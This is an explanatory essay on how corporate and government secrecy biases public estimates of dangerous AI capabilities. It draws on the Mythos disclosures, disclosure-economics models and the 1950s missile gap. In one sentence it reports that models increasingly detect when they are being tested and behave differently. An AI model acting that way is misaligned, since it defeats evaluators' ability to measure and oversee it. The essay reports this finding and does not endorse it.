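# How Secrecy Distorts Public Assessment of Dangerous AI Capabilities

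## What is kept secret about AI capabilities, and from whom?

Most people who judge how dangerous AI is have never used the most capable systems. They rely on what companies and governments choose, or are allowed, to disclose. On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Software makers had repaired fewer than one in a hundred of these flaws, so Anthropic described almost none of them, and readers had to take most of the claim on trust.

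Anthropic published a cryptographic hash for many of the flaws it would not describe. A hash is a short string computed from a text in such a way that nobody can work back from the string to the text. Once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the text by April and has not changed it since. Until then, the hash does not show that the flaw exists or is serious.

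Experts split over the announcement. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, said in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* that a large fraction of his colleagues saw "more of the same". The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with early access to the model, found that it succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 percent of the time, though against targets that lacked many real-world defences. The Institute's testers were insiders, meaning people with access to unreleased models, company records or classified results. Outsiders, including the public, journalists, legislators, and most researchers and forecasters, judge without that access.

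### Four separate secrets

The most basic fact a developer can keep secret is that a system exists. The public learned of Anthropic's Mythos by accident on 26 March 2026, when Anthropic had already finished training the model and selected customers were trying it out. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that an error in a publishing tool had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of the model.

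A system's capabilities can stay secret after its existence is known. For the twelve days between the leak and the announcement, outsiders had mostly general descriptions of the model. A spokesperson called it a step change, and the leaked draft described it as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. A 245-page technical document with test results came out only on 7 April.

A company can also let everyone use a system while hiding how it was made. Anyone can test the Claude models on sale, but in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company describes the training data for two of them as a "proprietary mix" of sources including public web pages, licensed data and paid contractors' work. Companies can also withhold the methods behind a single result. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses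 in widely used encryption, but the companies did not say how.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well safeguards work. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, tested whether people could exploit Claude's answers to develop nuclear weapons. The model was on sale and the tests were public knowledge, but Firstpost reported that Anthropic had disclosed no findings. Anthropic later described one safeguard, a program called a classifier that flags worrying nuclear questions. It reported that NNSA had checked the classifier's scores on hundreds of invented prompts and found that they matched the expected labels. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. Her objection depends on what the model could do without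 the classifier, which outsiders do not know. So a company can publish a good score for a safeguard while outsiders remain unable to tell how much danger the safeguard prevents.

US nuclear rules make much the same distinctions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that the fact, time and place of a nuclear test are public, along with a rough range for its yield, such as "less than 20 kilotons". They presume that detailed weapon designs are secret. They may acknowledge that a weapon has certain safety features, but its vulnerabilities to sabotage or unauthorised use stay secret.

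### Who imposes secrecy, and whom it binds

When a government classifies information, it legally restricts it to people who hold a security clearance and need it for their work. In the US, the ordinary system rests on Executive Order 13526 and covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. It binds officials and contractors with clearances. It normally doesn't cover what a company discovers with its own money, but the government has begun to classify facts about AI. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, singles out models that meet a classified threshold of cyber capability.

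Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to hide. It binds employees and anyone who gets the information by theft or breach of trust, but it does not stop a rival from working out the same thing independently. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list some of what AI developers know and outsiders often do not: the training data, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal evaluations. They accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep training data private, such as model security, but point out that silence can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

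Contracts can extend secrecy beyond a company's own staff. A developer can require outsiders to stay silent in exchange for access to an unreleased model, and the people best placed to check the company's claims are often those given access. Project Glasswing gave eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos. Anthropic committed to reporting publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, as far as it could disclose it, while the partners committed to sharing information with one another, as far as they were able.

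People also withhold information because the information itself could do harm, even when no law requires them to. By custom, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the program's maintainers first and the public after they fix it. Anthropic cited this custom to explain why it said so little about Mythos's discoveries. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021) recounts that the physicists who discovered in the late 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction was possible tried to keep some of their results quiet. In the 1950s the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine firmly opposed to secrecy, chose not to publish what it knew about the hydrogen bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that its editors could always publish later but could not take the information back once it was out. Such restraint binds only the person who exercises it, so the next researcher to find the same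 software flaw may publish or exploit it.

One project can involve several kinds of secrecy. To build the nuclear classifier, NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic. They tested the classifier on invented prompts because NNSA had to protect classified knowledge and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

### Restricted Data

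Restricted Data is a category of nuclear information that is subject to stricter rules than the rest. Congress created it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which was replaced by the 1954 Act. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry gives the 1954 definition, which covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the information or removed it from the category.

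The definition depends on the subject of the information, regardless of who had the idea or where, so people came to call such knowledge "born secret". The phrase is slightly too strong for the current rules. New information that fits the definition counts as classified until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification has reviewed it. The director may then confirm the classification only if there is a reasonable expectation that release would cause undue risk to security, and may not confirm it if significant doubt remains about the need to classify.

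| | Ordinary classification | Restricted Data | Company confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy begins | when an official decides that the information needs protection | when the information comes into being, pending review | when the company chooses |
| It can cover | the government's information | anyone's information, including a private citizen's | the company's own information |
| Secrecy ends | often at a date or event set in advance | only when an official decides to release the information | when the company publishes, or someone else makes the same discovery public |

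The government's power over private citizens' work has few parallels in American law. Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can use it, and they must do so in writing. The department must then notify the public, though without giving details. The government last used this power in 2001, according to a Federation of American Scientists review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy.

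A leak does not by itself declassify Restricted Data, and a person with access who sees a suspected secret in print is not allowed to confirm it or comment on its accuracy. A weapons physicist who knows that a figure in a newspaper is wrong may therefore have to leave the error uncorrected, whether the figure is alarming or reassuring.

Nuclear secrecy rules give outsiders some protections that company secrecy does not. Officials may not classify nuclear information to conceal violations of law or administrative error, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition, and anyone may propose that the department declassify something. Officials may not always follow these limits. A company, by contrast, may keep its test results private specifically to stay ahead of competitors, and it has no general duty to answer an outsider who asks for them.

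### What outsiders try to estimate

Outsiders want to know what the best existing AI system can do, whether or not it has been released. They also want to know how fast capability is growing and when some system will cross a given threshold, such as being able to break into well-defended networks unaided. The hardest question is how likely harm is, which depends on capability, safeguards, who has access, and how well the targets defend themselves. Swire distinguished present capability from probable harm when he advised every defender to take Mythos seriously but still expected far less damage than the worst-case scenarios would suggest.

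The public evidence is of mixed quality. It includes scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the technical documents that companies issue with their models, reports from evaluators with special access, and what users find by trying released models. Benchmarks stop being useful once many models score near the top, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect that they are being tested in some cases and behave differently. Most researchers cannot independently repeat a developer's work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Incidents also provide evidence, though often second-hand. For example, the public learned from Nolan and others that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to infiltrate roughly 30 organisations, and those reports relied on Anthropic's own investigation.

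Leaks fill some gaps, but they need careful reading. Wellerstein thinks journalists mostly get nuclear secrets from officials who want to get a programme cancelled or damage a rival, and who pass on a very incomplete version of the argument inside government. The Mythos leak seems to have been accidental, but it exposed a draft of the company's own publicity.

### Uncertain estimates and biased ones

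Missing information can make an estimate uncertain, meaning it could be well off in either direction, or biased, meaning it tends to be off in one direction. The average squared error of an estimate equals its variance (the spread caused by chance) plus the square of its bias. More evidence of the same kind reduces the variance but not the bias.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 hacking tasks and succeeds at 400. An outsider who sees 25 results drawn at random will estimate a success rate of 40 percent, give or take about ten points. With 400 random results, the margin falls to about two points. Now suppose the company is twice as likely to publish a success as a failure, because successes make news. About 57 percent of the published results will be successes, and more results chosen the same way will make outsiders more confident in the wrong estimate. If the company is instead half as likely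 to publish a success as a failure, because successes are dangerous to describe, outsiders will see a success rate of 25 percent. Outsiders could correct for the bias if they knew how the company chose which results to publish, but they seldom do, and both motives may affect the same announcement.

The Mythos disclosures were not a random sample, because Anthropic could describe only the one percent of flaws that had already been repaired. The examples it chose were presumably among the more striking, and included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. But flaws that are hard to repair would have been missing from the public sample, and some of those may be worse. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

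Careless reading can also turn uncertainty into bias. Bengio and colleagues caution that finding no risk in testing does not mean the risk is low, particularly if the testers had little time or access. A failed search leaves the question partly open, so a reader who treats it as proof that the risk is absent lowers their estimate without good reason.

### Why look at nuclear secrecy?

Nuclear secrecy put outsiders, including powerful people, in a similar position for decades. When the atomic bomb was nearly ready, the head of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built it, counted seven members of Congress who had officially been told. Harry Truman learned of it only on becoming president. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published the Smyth Report, a history of the project whose contents officials had selected. It sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of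 1946. Wellerstein argues that such releases can serve secrecy, because disclosing some facts helps justify withholding others. AI companies may be doing something comparable, intentionally or not, when they publish long technical documents about models that outsiders can't use.

Another advantage of the nuclear record is that historians can compare what the public believed with what was true. Between 1993 and 1997, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a complete list of US nuclear explosive tests with their yields, and the inventories of highly enriched uranium and weapons-grade plutonium. Hardly any such comparison is possible yet for unreleased AI models.

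The analogy has limits, mostly because of who builds AI and why. The Manhattan Project had one customer and hid from most of its own workers what they were making; Wellerstein guesses that about one percent of them knew. AI companies are private firms that want buyers, investors and recruits to know how good their models are, so they have a reason to advertise that a weapons laboratory lacks. They also sell their models, so outsiders can try them. By October 2026, for example, qualified security professionals could apply to use a later Mythos model. Much AI secrecy is therefore a delay between when a company has a capability and when outsiders can observe it. The delay is not always short or complete, and Bengio and colleagues note that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public.

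AI capabilities also spread faster. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima had shown that such a weapon was possible. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cites a source who said, on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for limited release. This faster spread is partly because an AI secret is more useful to whoever obtains it. Wellerstein doubts that written information alone ever got a country very far towards a bomb, because the country still needed skilled people and enormous plants. He makes an exception for software, because the code of a computer virus is already the finished weapon. An AI model is more like the virus than the bomb, because although training one takes a great deal of money and hardware, a thief who copies a finished model needs only the computers to run it.

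## How does missing information bias an outsider's forecast?

Economists have shown that, under ideal conditions, someone who withholds information gains nothing, because the audience can infer what they are hiding. AI developers do keep secrets, so some of those conditions must fail for them, and the error in an outsider's forecast depends on which ones.

### Why silence should give a secret away

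Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many are inside. He can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later and hold him to his word, but he can be vague or say nothing. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box holds fewer than three apples, because with three he could have said "at least three" and charged more. The same reasoning rules out two apples and one, so the buyer offers the price of an empty box. A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, since with seven he would have said seven. He gains nothing by being vague, so he states the true number.

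*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a Stanford University lecture by Smith, uses students' grades to show the same logic working from the top down. Suppose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 and students choose whether to show theirs. If only students above 3.8 do so, observers assume everyone else has a 2.9, the average of the silent group. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by showing their grades. That lowers the silent group's average to 2.45, so more students show theirs, and so on until observers assume that any silent student has the lowest possible grade. Economists call this process unravelling.

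Milgrom (1981) proved a more general version in *Good News and Bad News*. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't falsify them. Because he could always show all the data, he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would. The buyer's opinion is therefore never too low. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so the opinion can't ever be too high either. This means the salesman conceals nothing that would change the buyer's opinion. Concealing more wouldn't help him, because the buyer assumes that anything he withholds is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

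"Unfavourable" here means the opposite of what the silent party wants people to believe. Outsiders should take silence as a sign of danger if a developer wants its model to seem harmless, and as a sign of weakness if it wants the model to seem powerful. Either way, complete unravelling would leave outsiders with no bias.

Grossman and Milgrom's result depends on strong assumptions. Disclosure must cost nothing, and the audience must be able to verify what is disclosed and know that the silent party has something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders can rarely verify such a statement about an unreleased AI model.

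Grossman argued that sellers can offer warranties for qualities that buyers can't check. A carmaker who can't prove that a car is well built can promise to pay if it breaks down, and buyers will be suspicious of a seller who promises less than full coverage. An AI developer could likewise promise to pay for any damage its model does, but no company could pay for the damage in the worst cases, and many of the victims would never have been its customers.

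### Why companies stay silent anyway

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops partway if disclosure harms the discloser. Suppose outsiders rate an unreleased model's capability from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely beforehand, and the developer wants the model to look as capable as possible. Suppose also that publishing a test result hurts the developer as much as a 20-point drop in the rating would, perhaps because it helps rivals. The developer then publishes only scores above 40. Outsiders who understand this rate a silent developer's model at 20, the average of the hidden range. A developer with a score of exactly 40 gains nothing by publishing, since 40 minus the 20-point harm is also 20. These outsiders are right on average but can be far off about a particular model. If a silent developer's model scored 38, they underrate it by 18 points.

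Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm the business. One answer, set out by Smith, is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager knows anything, so managers with bad news can pass as managers with no news. Suppose that, in the example above, there is no cost of publishing but there is an even chance that the developer never ran the test. A developer that did run it will hide any score below about 41. Outsiders will also rate a silent developer at about 41, because many silent developers have nothing to report and their models would score 50 on average. If outsiders think there is only a one in ten chance that the developer skipped the test, the cut-off falls to 24. Learning that a test took place therefore helps outsiders even if they never see the result.

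Outsiders can infer less from silence when the developer or its partner has a reason for it that doesn't depend on the test results. The NNSA, for example, had classified knowledge to protect whether or not its tests of Claude gave alarming results. If the agency and Anthropic would have stayed silent either way, outsiders can't infer anything about the results from their silence.

The reason for silence can even affect whether outsiders estimate too high or too low. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, modelled a company whose investors have some private information. If investors know that the manager is informed and disclosure is costly, the company's shares trade below their expected value. If investors doubt that the manager is informed, the shares can trade above it.

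Companies can also mislead by publishing a lot. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests, with scores scattered evenly between 0 and 100, and publishes the best five. The published scores will average about 86. To correct for the selection, a reader has to know that there were 20 tests, and can then assume that the other 15 scores were no higher than the lowest of the five. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) similarly points out that developers can curate benchmark results and model cards (documents describing a model) when publishing them is voluntary. It compares them with voluntary nutrition labels, which makers of healthier foods tend to adopt and makers of unhealthy foods often leave off.

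### Prestige or regulation

If outsiders corrected for all of this, secrecy would make their estimates less precise but not biased. The bias comes from treating published results as typical. In the example with an even chance that the developer never ran the test, a developer that wants prestige publishes only capability scores above 41, which average 71. A developer that fears regulation hides scores that look dangerous and publishes only those below 59, which average 29. The true average is 50 in both cases, so a reader who treats the published scores as typical overestimates capability by 21 points in the first case and underestimates it by 21 in the second.

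Most developers probably want both prestige and freedom from regulation. Smith describes economic models in which a company faces a second, hostile audience, usually a competitor who will enter the market if business looks good. In a 1990 model by Wagenhofer, the company may disclose only moderate values. An AI developer that faces investors and regulators could likewise keep quiet about both its disappointing systems and its frightening ones. Outsiders would then underestimate the most dangerous systems in particular.

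Darrough and Stoughton (1990) found that a company discloses everything if its competitor will probably enter the market anyway, but may hide some or all of what it knows if the competitor's decision depends on the disclosure. By analogy, a developer that expects strict regulation regardless has little to lose by announcing a danger, while one whose announcement might bring about that regulation has good reason to stay silent. If so, outsiders would be least likely to hear about a danger when the news would most affect regulation.

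Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that managers forecast bad results more often than the standard models predict. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear that investors will sue them for staying silent. Those motives could also lead an AI developer to announce a dangerous capability. But the announcement could also promote the product, since a model that can break into any computer is impressive. An outsider can't tell from the announcement alone whether the developer was motivated more by these concerns or by publicity.

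It is unclear how many people treat silence with suspicion. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reported that people think badly of those who withhold information about themselves, but a 2024 attempt to replicate the study failed. Silence is hard to interpret partly because readers must reason about results they have not seen. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* cites several studies in which people did better at such problems when the presentation drew their attention to every possibility, which a company does not do when it leaves out a test result.

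### How much silence should change an estimate

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and the developer publishes no test results. The outsider believes that a developer would stay silent 90 percent of the time if its model was dangerous and 60 percent of the time if it was not. Out of 1,000 such models, the developers of 180 of the 200 dangerous ones and 480 of the 800 harmless ones would stay silent. So 180 of the 660 models with silent developers would be dangerous, and the outsider should raise the estimate from 20 percent to about 27 percent.

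The estimate rises by only seven points because most developers with harmless models are silent too. Silence is 1.5 times as likely from a developer with a dangerous model (90%) as from one with a harmless model (60%), so the outsider's odds that the model is dangerous rise from 1:4 to 1.5:4. If both kinds of developer were equally likely to be silent, the outsider would have no reason to change the estimate, even if every developer were silent.

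If silence raises the estimate, publication has to lower it. Of the 340 developers that publish, only 20 have a dangerous model, or about 6 percent. The estimates of 27 percent after silence and 6 percent after publication, weighted by how often each happens, average to the original 20 percent. An outsider who grows more worried when developers are silent and also, on average, when they publish must be making a mistake.

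Silence has the opposite effect if developers seek prestige by announcing dangerous capabilities. Suppose only 30 percent of developers with a dangerous model would keep quiet about it, while 90 percent of those with a harmless model would have nothing worth announcing. Silence then lowers the estimate from 20 percent to about 8. An outsider who mistakes a prestige-seeking developer for one that fears regulation will raise the estimate to 27 percent when it should have fallen to about 8.

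An outsider can also easily count the same silence more than once. If the outsider in the original example treats each month without results as new evidence and multiplies the odds by 1.5 every time, the estimate reaches 74 percent after six months. But if the developer decided at the start to publish nothing, the later months add no information and the estimate should stay at 27 percent.

### What a release lag does to a forecast

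The release lag, the delay before outsiders can observe a capability, hides a larger gap when progress is fast. Suppose a measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, doubles every four months. With a six-month lag, the level insiders see is one and a half doublings ahead of the public level, or about 2.8 times as high (2^1.5).

A constant lag does not distort the trend. If public results always run six months behind hidden ones, the two curves have the same shape, so an outsider who plots the public results will measure the correct doubling time. Every date will be six months late, but an outsider who knows the length of the lag can subtract it.

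A changing lag is worse than a constant one because it distorts the apparent rate of progress. Suppose the lag grows steadily from two months to eight over a year. At the start of the year, outsiders see the capability that insiders had two months earlier. At the end, they see what insiders had four months into the year. Outsiders have seen only six months of progress in twelve months, so they conclude that capability doubles every eight months when it actually doubles every four. In general, the apparent rate of progress is the true rate multiplied by one minus the number of months the lag grows each month, which is 0.5 here. A shrinking lag makes progress look faster than it is, because old and new results come out close together.

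| Lag over the year | Growth that outsiders see | Growth that insiders see | Doubling time that outsiders infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays at 6 months | 8-fold | 8-fold | 4 months |
| grows from 2 to 8 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 8 months |
| shrinks from 8 to 2 months | 23-fold | 8-fold | 2.7 months |

These errors compound when someone forecasts a date. At the end of the year in which the lag grew to eight months, insiders are already at four times the best public level. If a model becomes dangerous at 16 times that public level, insiders need two more doublings, which will take eight months. An outsider who knows the true doubling time but forgets the lag counts four doublings and predicts 16 months. An outsider who also relies on the apparent doubling time of eight months predicts 32 months, and misjudging the trend accounts for 16 of the 24 months of error.

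A growing disclosure lag also looks the same in public data as a real slowdown in progress. Outsiders need other evidence to tell them apart, such as the dates when companies finished training their models. If a company ends a long period of secrecy by publishing everything at once, the sudden jump may look like a breakthrough. People who had underestimated the danger could then overestimate how fast it is growing.

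### Do people trust secrets too much?

Besides misinterpreting missing information, outsiders may give a claim too much weight because it rests on secret information. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested this in three experiments on US foreign policy.

*how secrecy can distort data* (2013), an article about the research, describes the first two experiments. In the first, 97 Americans recruited online played a State Department adviser and judged whether the US should support four foreign politicians, after reading one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each. The researchers told some participants that the unfavourable facts were classified and the favourable ones public, and told others the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 2.53 when the unfavourable facts were secret and 3.01 when the favourable facts were secret.

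In the second experiment, 56 students at the University of Colorado read two real government papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. According to Schneier on Security's *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, the papers argued opposite sides, and the researchers randomly chose which one to describe as formerly classified. Students rated the Council's paper 8 out of 11 on average if they thought it had been secret, and 6.89 if they thought it had always been public.

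Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, reports a smaller difference for the same experiment, 7.46 against 6.93. If those figures average the two papers equally, the label made almost no difference to ratings of the State Department's paper. In the third experiment in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, people again rated a Council document more highly when they thought it was secret. They also thought better of decisions that other people had based on secret information.

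These effects are modest, the samples were small, and there seem to be no published direct replications. The participants were also not intelligence professionals. Still, the design is sound on the main point, because the researchers changed only the label and not the text.

It is less clear that the participants made a mistake. In a comment on Richey's post, Dick Heuer asked what evidence there was that a classified report is less likely to be accurate than a newspaper story on the same events. If secret information is usually better, it makes sense to trust it more. Another commenter replied that this rule works only while the "classified" label is a good guide to quality, and that officials make the label less reliable when they classify too much. AI companies would likewise make "too dangerous to publish" a less reliable label if they came to apply it to ordinary results.

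The finding about other people's decisions is the most relevant to AI. The participants could read the secret papers themselves, whereas someone outside an AI company usually hears only that insiders have seen worrying or reassuring evidence and acted on it. If the effect carries over, it will push outsiders towards whatever insiders say, which could make outsiders too afraid or too complacent.

### When people can see that something is missing

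Visible gaps may have the opposite effect and make people distrust official claims. Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2021), in *Classified or Coverup?*, studied beliefs about TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded near New York in 1996. Investigators blamed a fuel tank, but in a popular conspiracy theory the cause was a US Navy missile. Of 2,524 people recruited online, some read three government documents that supported the official account. Others read the same text with black boxes added over blank space, so that parts looked censored. A control group read recipes.

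On a scale from 1 to 6, belief in a conspiracy averaged 2.60 in the control group, 2.32 among people who read clean documents, and 2.52 among those who read documents with black boxes. The boxes hid nothing, but they undid about 70 percent of the documents' effect. The share of people who leaned towards the conspiracy theory was 26 percent in the control group, 18 percent with clean documents, and 24 percent with black boxes. In a second experiment, the researchers told readers that the government had removed material for reasons of aviation safety and national security. Belief was still higher with black boxes than with clean documents, but both versions now lowered it relative to the control group.

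Nyhan and colleagues think people assume that a government that blacks out text must have something to hide. This is a crude version of Milgrom's scepticism, and it misleads people here because the redactions were unrelated to what the documents proved. Readers may react similarly to a developer's reassuring safety document if it has obvious omissions. They may also react this way to an alarming document if they suspect the developer is hiding how weak the evidence is. How readers fill the gap depends on what they think the company is trying to conceal.

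### Assuming the worst

Sometimes an outsider has too little information to settle on any probability. Decision theorists call this ambiguity, as opposed to risk, where people know the odds. One cautious rule for acting under ambiguity is to work out each option's average result under each probability that seems plausible, then choose the option whose worst average is least bad.

Suppose a hospital thinks the chance that hackers will use a hidden AI model against it is between 5 and 40 percent. An attack would cost $10 million, and defences that would stop it cost $3 million. If the hospital plans for the worst case, it buys the defences, because a 40 percent chance of an attack has an expected cost of $4 million. At the midpoint of the range, 22.5 percent, the expected cost is only $2.25 million, and the defences are not worth the money. Now suppose the developer publishes enough for the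 hospital to narrow the range to between 20 and 25 percent. The midpoint is the same, but the expected cost in the worst case falls to $2.5 million, so the hospital no longer buys the defences. More secrecy can therefore make cautious people more alarmed even when it leaves their best guess unchanged.

The hospital's pessimism differs from that of Grossman's buyer. The buyer assumes the box is empty because a seller with apples would have said so, and in that setting the assumption is correct. The hospital has no such evidence for 40 percent. It uses the number because being caught unprepared would do so much harm, which may be a sensible way to plan. But the number is misleading when someone else quotes it as a forecast. Something similar happened with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans feared a nonexistent Soviet lead in long-range missiles.

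The worst case also depends on the decision. For a legislator considering a ban on a type of model, it might be a catastrophe after voting no, or the loss of a harmless and valuable technology after voting yes. Two legislators who both assume the worst can therefore vote differently.

### Leaks and rumours

Leaks give outsiders more definite information, but readers may trust a leaked document too much because it was secret. The Dish's *Our Secret Bias* (2013) relates a suggestion by Travers and colleagues that after WikiLeaks published American diplomatic documents, people who normally doubted the judgement of US officials accepted without question what those officials had written in private. Readers of the leaked Mythos publicity could easily have made the same mistake.

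Insiders often can't correct false rumours without revealing that others are true. Suppose a company denied every false rumour about its models and declined to comment on the true ones. Outsiders would soon learn that "no comment" means the rumour is true. To keep its secrets, the company has to refuse to comment on all rumours, so the false ones go uncorrected. An outsider should therefore infer almost nothing from a refusal to comment if the company always refuses, but quite a lot if it usually issues denials.

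Rumours can also lead people to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose an outsider starts at 20 percent and thinks a dangerous model's existence would make a news report about it twice as likely. One report should raise the estimate to 33 percent. Five independent reports would raise it to 89 percent, but five reports that all rely on the same anonymous source should leave it at about 33 percent. Secrecy makes it hard to tell these situations apart, because journalists who protect their sources can't say whether they all spoke to the same person.

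## When did nuclear secrecy make the public fear too much?

The missile gap of the late 1950s was a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that can carry nuclear warheads between continents. In early 1960, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have 140 to 200 ICBM launchers by mid-1961, but they had only four. The US government has since declassified many of its secret estimates, so historians can tell which of the public's mistakes came from US secrecy and which came from Soviet secrecy, which also misled US intelligence agencies.

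### From bombers to missiles

The missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air display in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new bomber that might have the range to reach the US. Air Force intelligence assumed the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew. By 1956 the National Intelligence Estimate, a secret forecast that US intelligence agencies prepare jointly, predicted that the Soviets would have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

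Economists at the CIA then noticed that the tail numbers in photographs of the planes ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory seemed to be building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, so Soviet output was about half the estimate. The Air Force resisted this conclusion, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. Its officers said the sample was too small. They also had an interest in a high estimate, because a large Soviet bomber force was a good argument for a large American one. In the end the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons.

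After the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the agencies dropped the bomber forecast but kept the reasoning behind it. American targeting studies had suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers for a successful attack, and analysts assumed the Soviets wanted that capability. Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and left the number at 500. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957), the agencies expected the Soviets to have their first ten ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959, about 100 a year later, and 500 within two or three years of the first ten, while the US planned to have 65 by 1961.

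### What the agencies projected

Evidence against these numbers soon appeared. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts expected the Soviets to test another 20 to 30 ICBMs by the following July. By late August the Soviets had tested only 15. The panel concluded that they were not rushing, and the agencies lowered their forecast. The table compares later forecasts with the actual number of Soviet launchers, as worked out by CIA analysts in the 1960s. The February 1960 figures also appear in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*.

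| Soviet ICBM launchers | Joint estimate, February 1960 | Air Force dissent, February 1960 | Joint estimate, June 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 91 |

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* counts only two deployed Soviet ICBMs at the end of 1960, perhaps because it leaves out launchers at the test range. It also finds that the US had at least as many ICBMs in place as the Soviets throughout the period.

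By August 1960 the agencies had re-examined all their evidence and still could not identify any operational launch site outside the test range. For mid-1963, the director of the CIA favoured a forecast of 400 launchers, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* reproduces the estimate, including an objection from the Army's intelligence chief that his colleagues were ignoring negative evidence and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

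The evidence against a large Soviet missile force was fairly strong. A working group had checked about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range, and rated four of the others as possible and none as probable. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, whom the Soviets could hardly have hidden. But American spy planes had not photographed the whole country, and Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that Air Force generals could always claim the missing missiles were in the areas nobody had seen. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, gave briefings on missiles they believed the Soviets had hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

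Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, acknowledged the problem in a draft briefing note of February 1961, which survives in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He was confident about the missile's design and performance because the US could watch the tests, but he called the evidence on how many the Soviets had built "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, and gave them because he thought the threat too important to leave out. The agencies therefore circulated precise-looking missile counts within the government, although this was the quantity they knew least about.

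### Who knew what, and who could say so

In the summer of 1958 Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator with presidential ambitions, heard that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. His informant was Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made America's Atlas ICBM. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, told them that the Soviets had tested six ICBMs. Lanphier objected that a country that had run only six tests could not have 100 missiles ready by 1959 or 1960. He was right that the two figures conflicted, but the CIA had counted the tests correctly and the mistake was in the forecast of 100 missiles.

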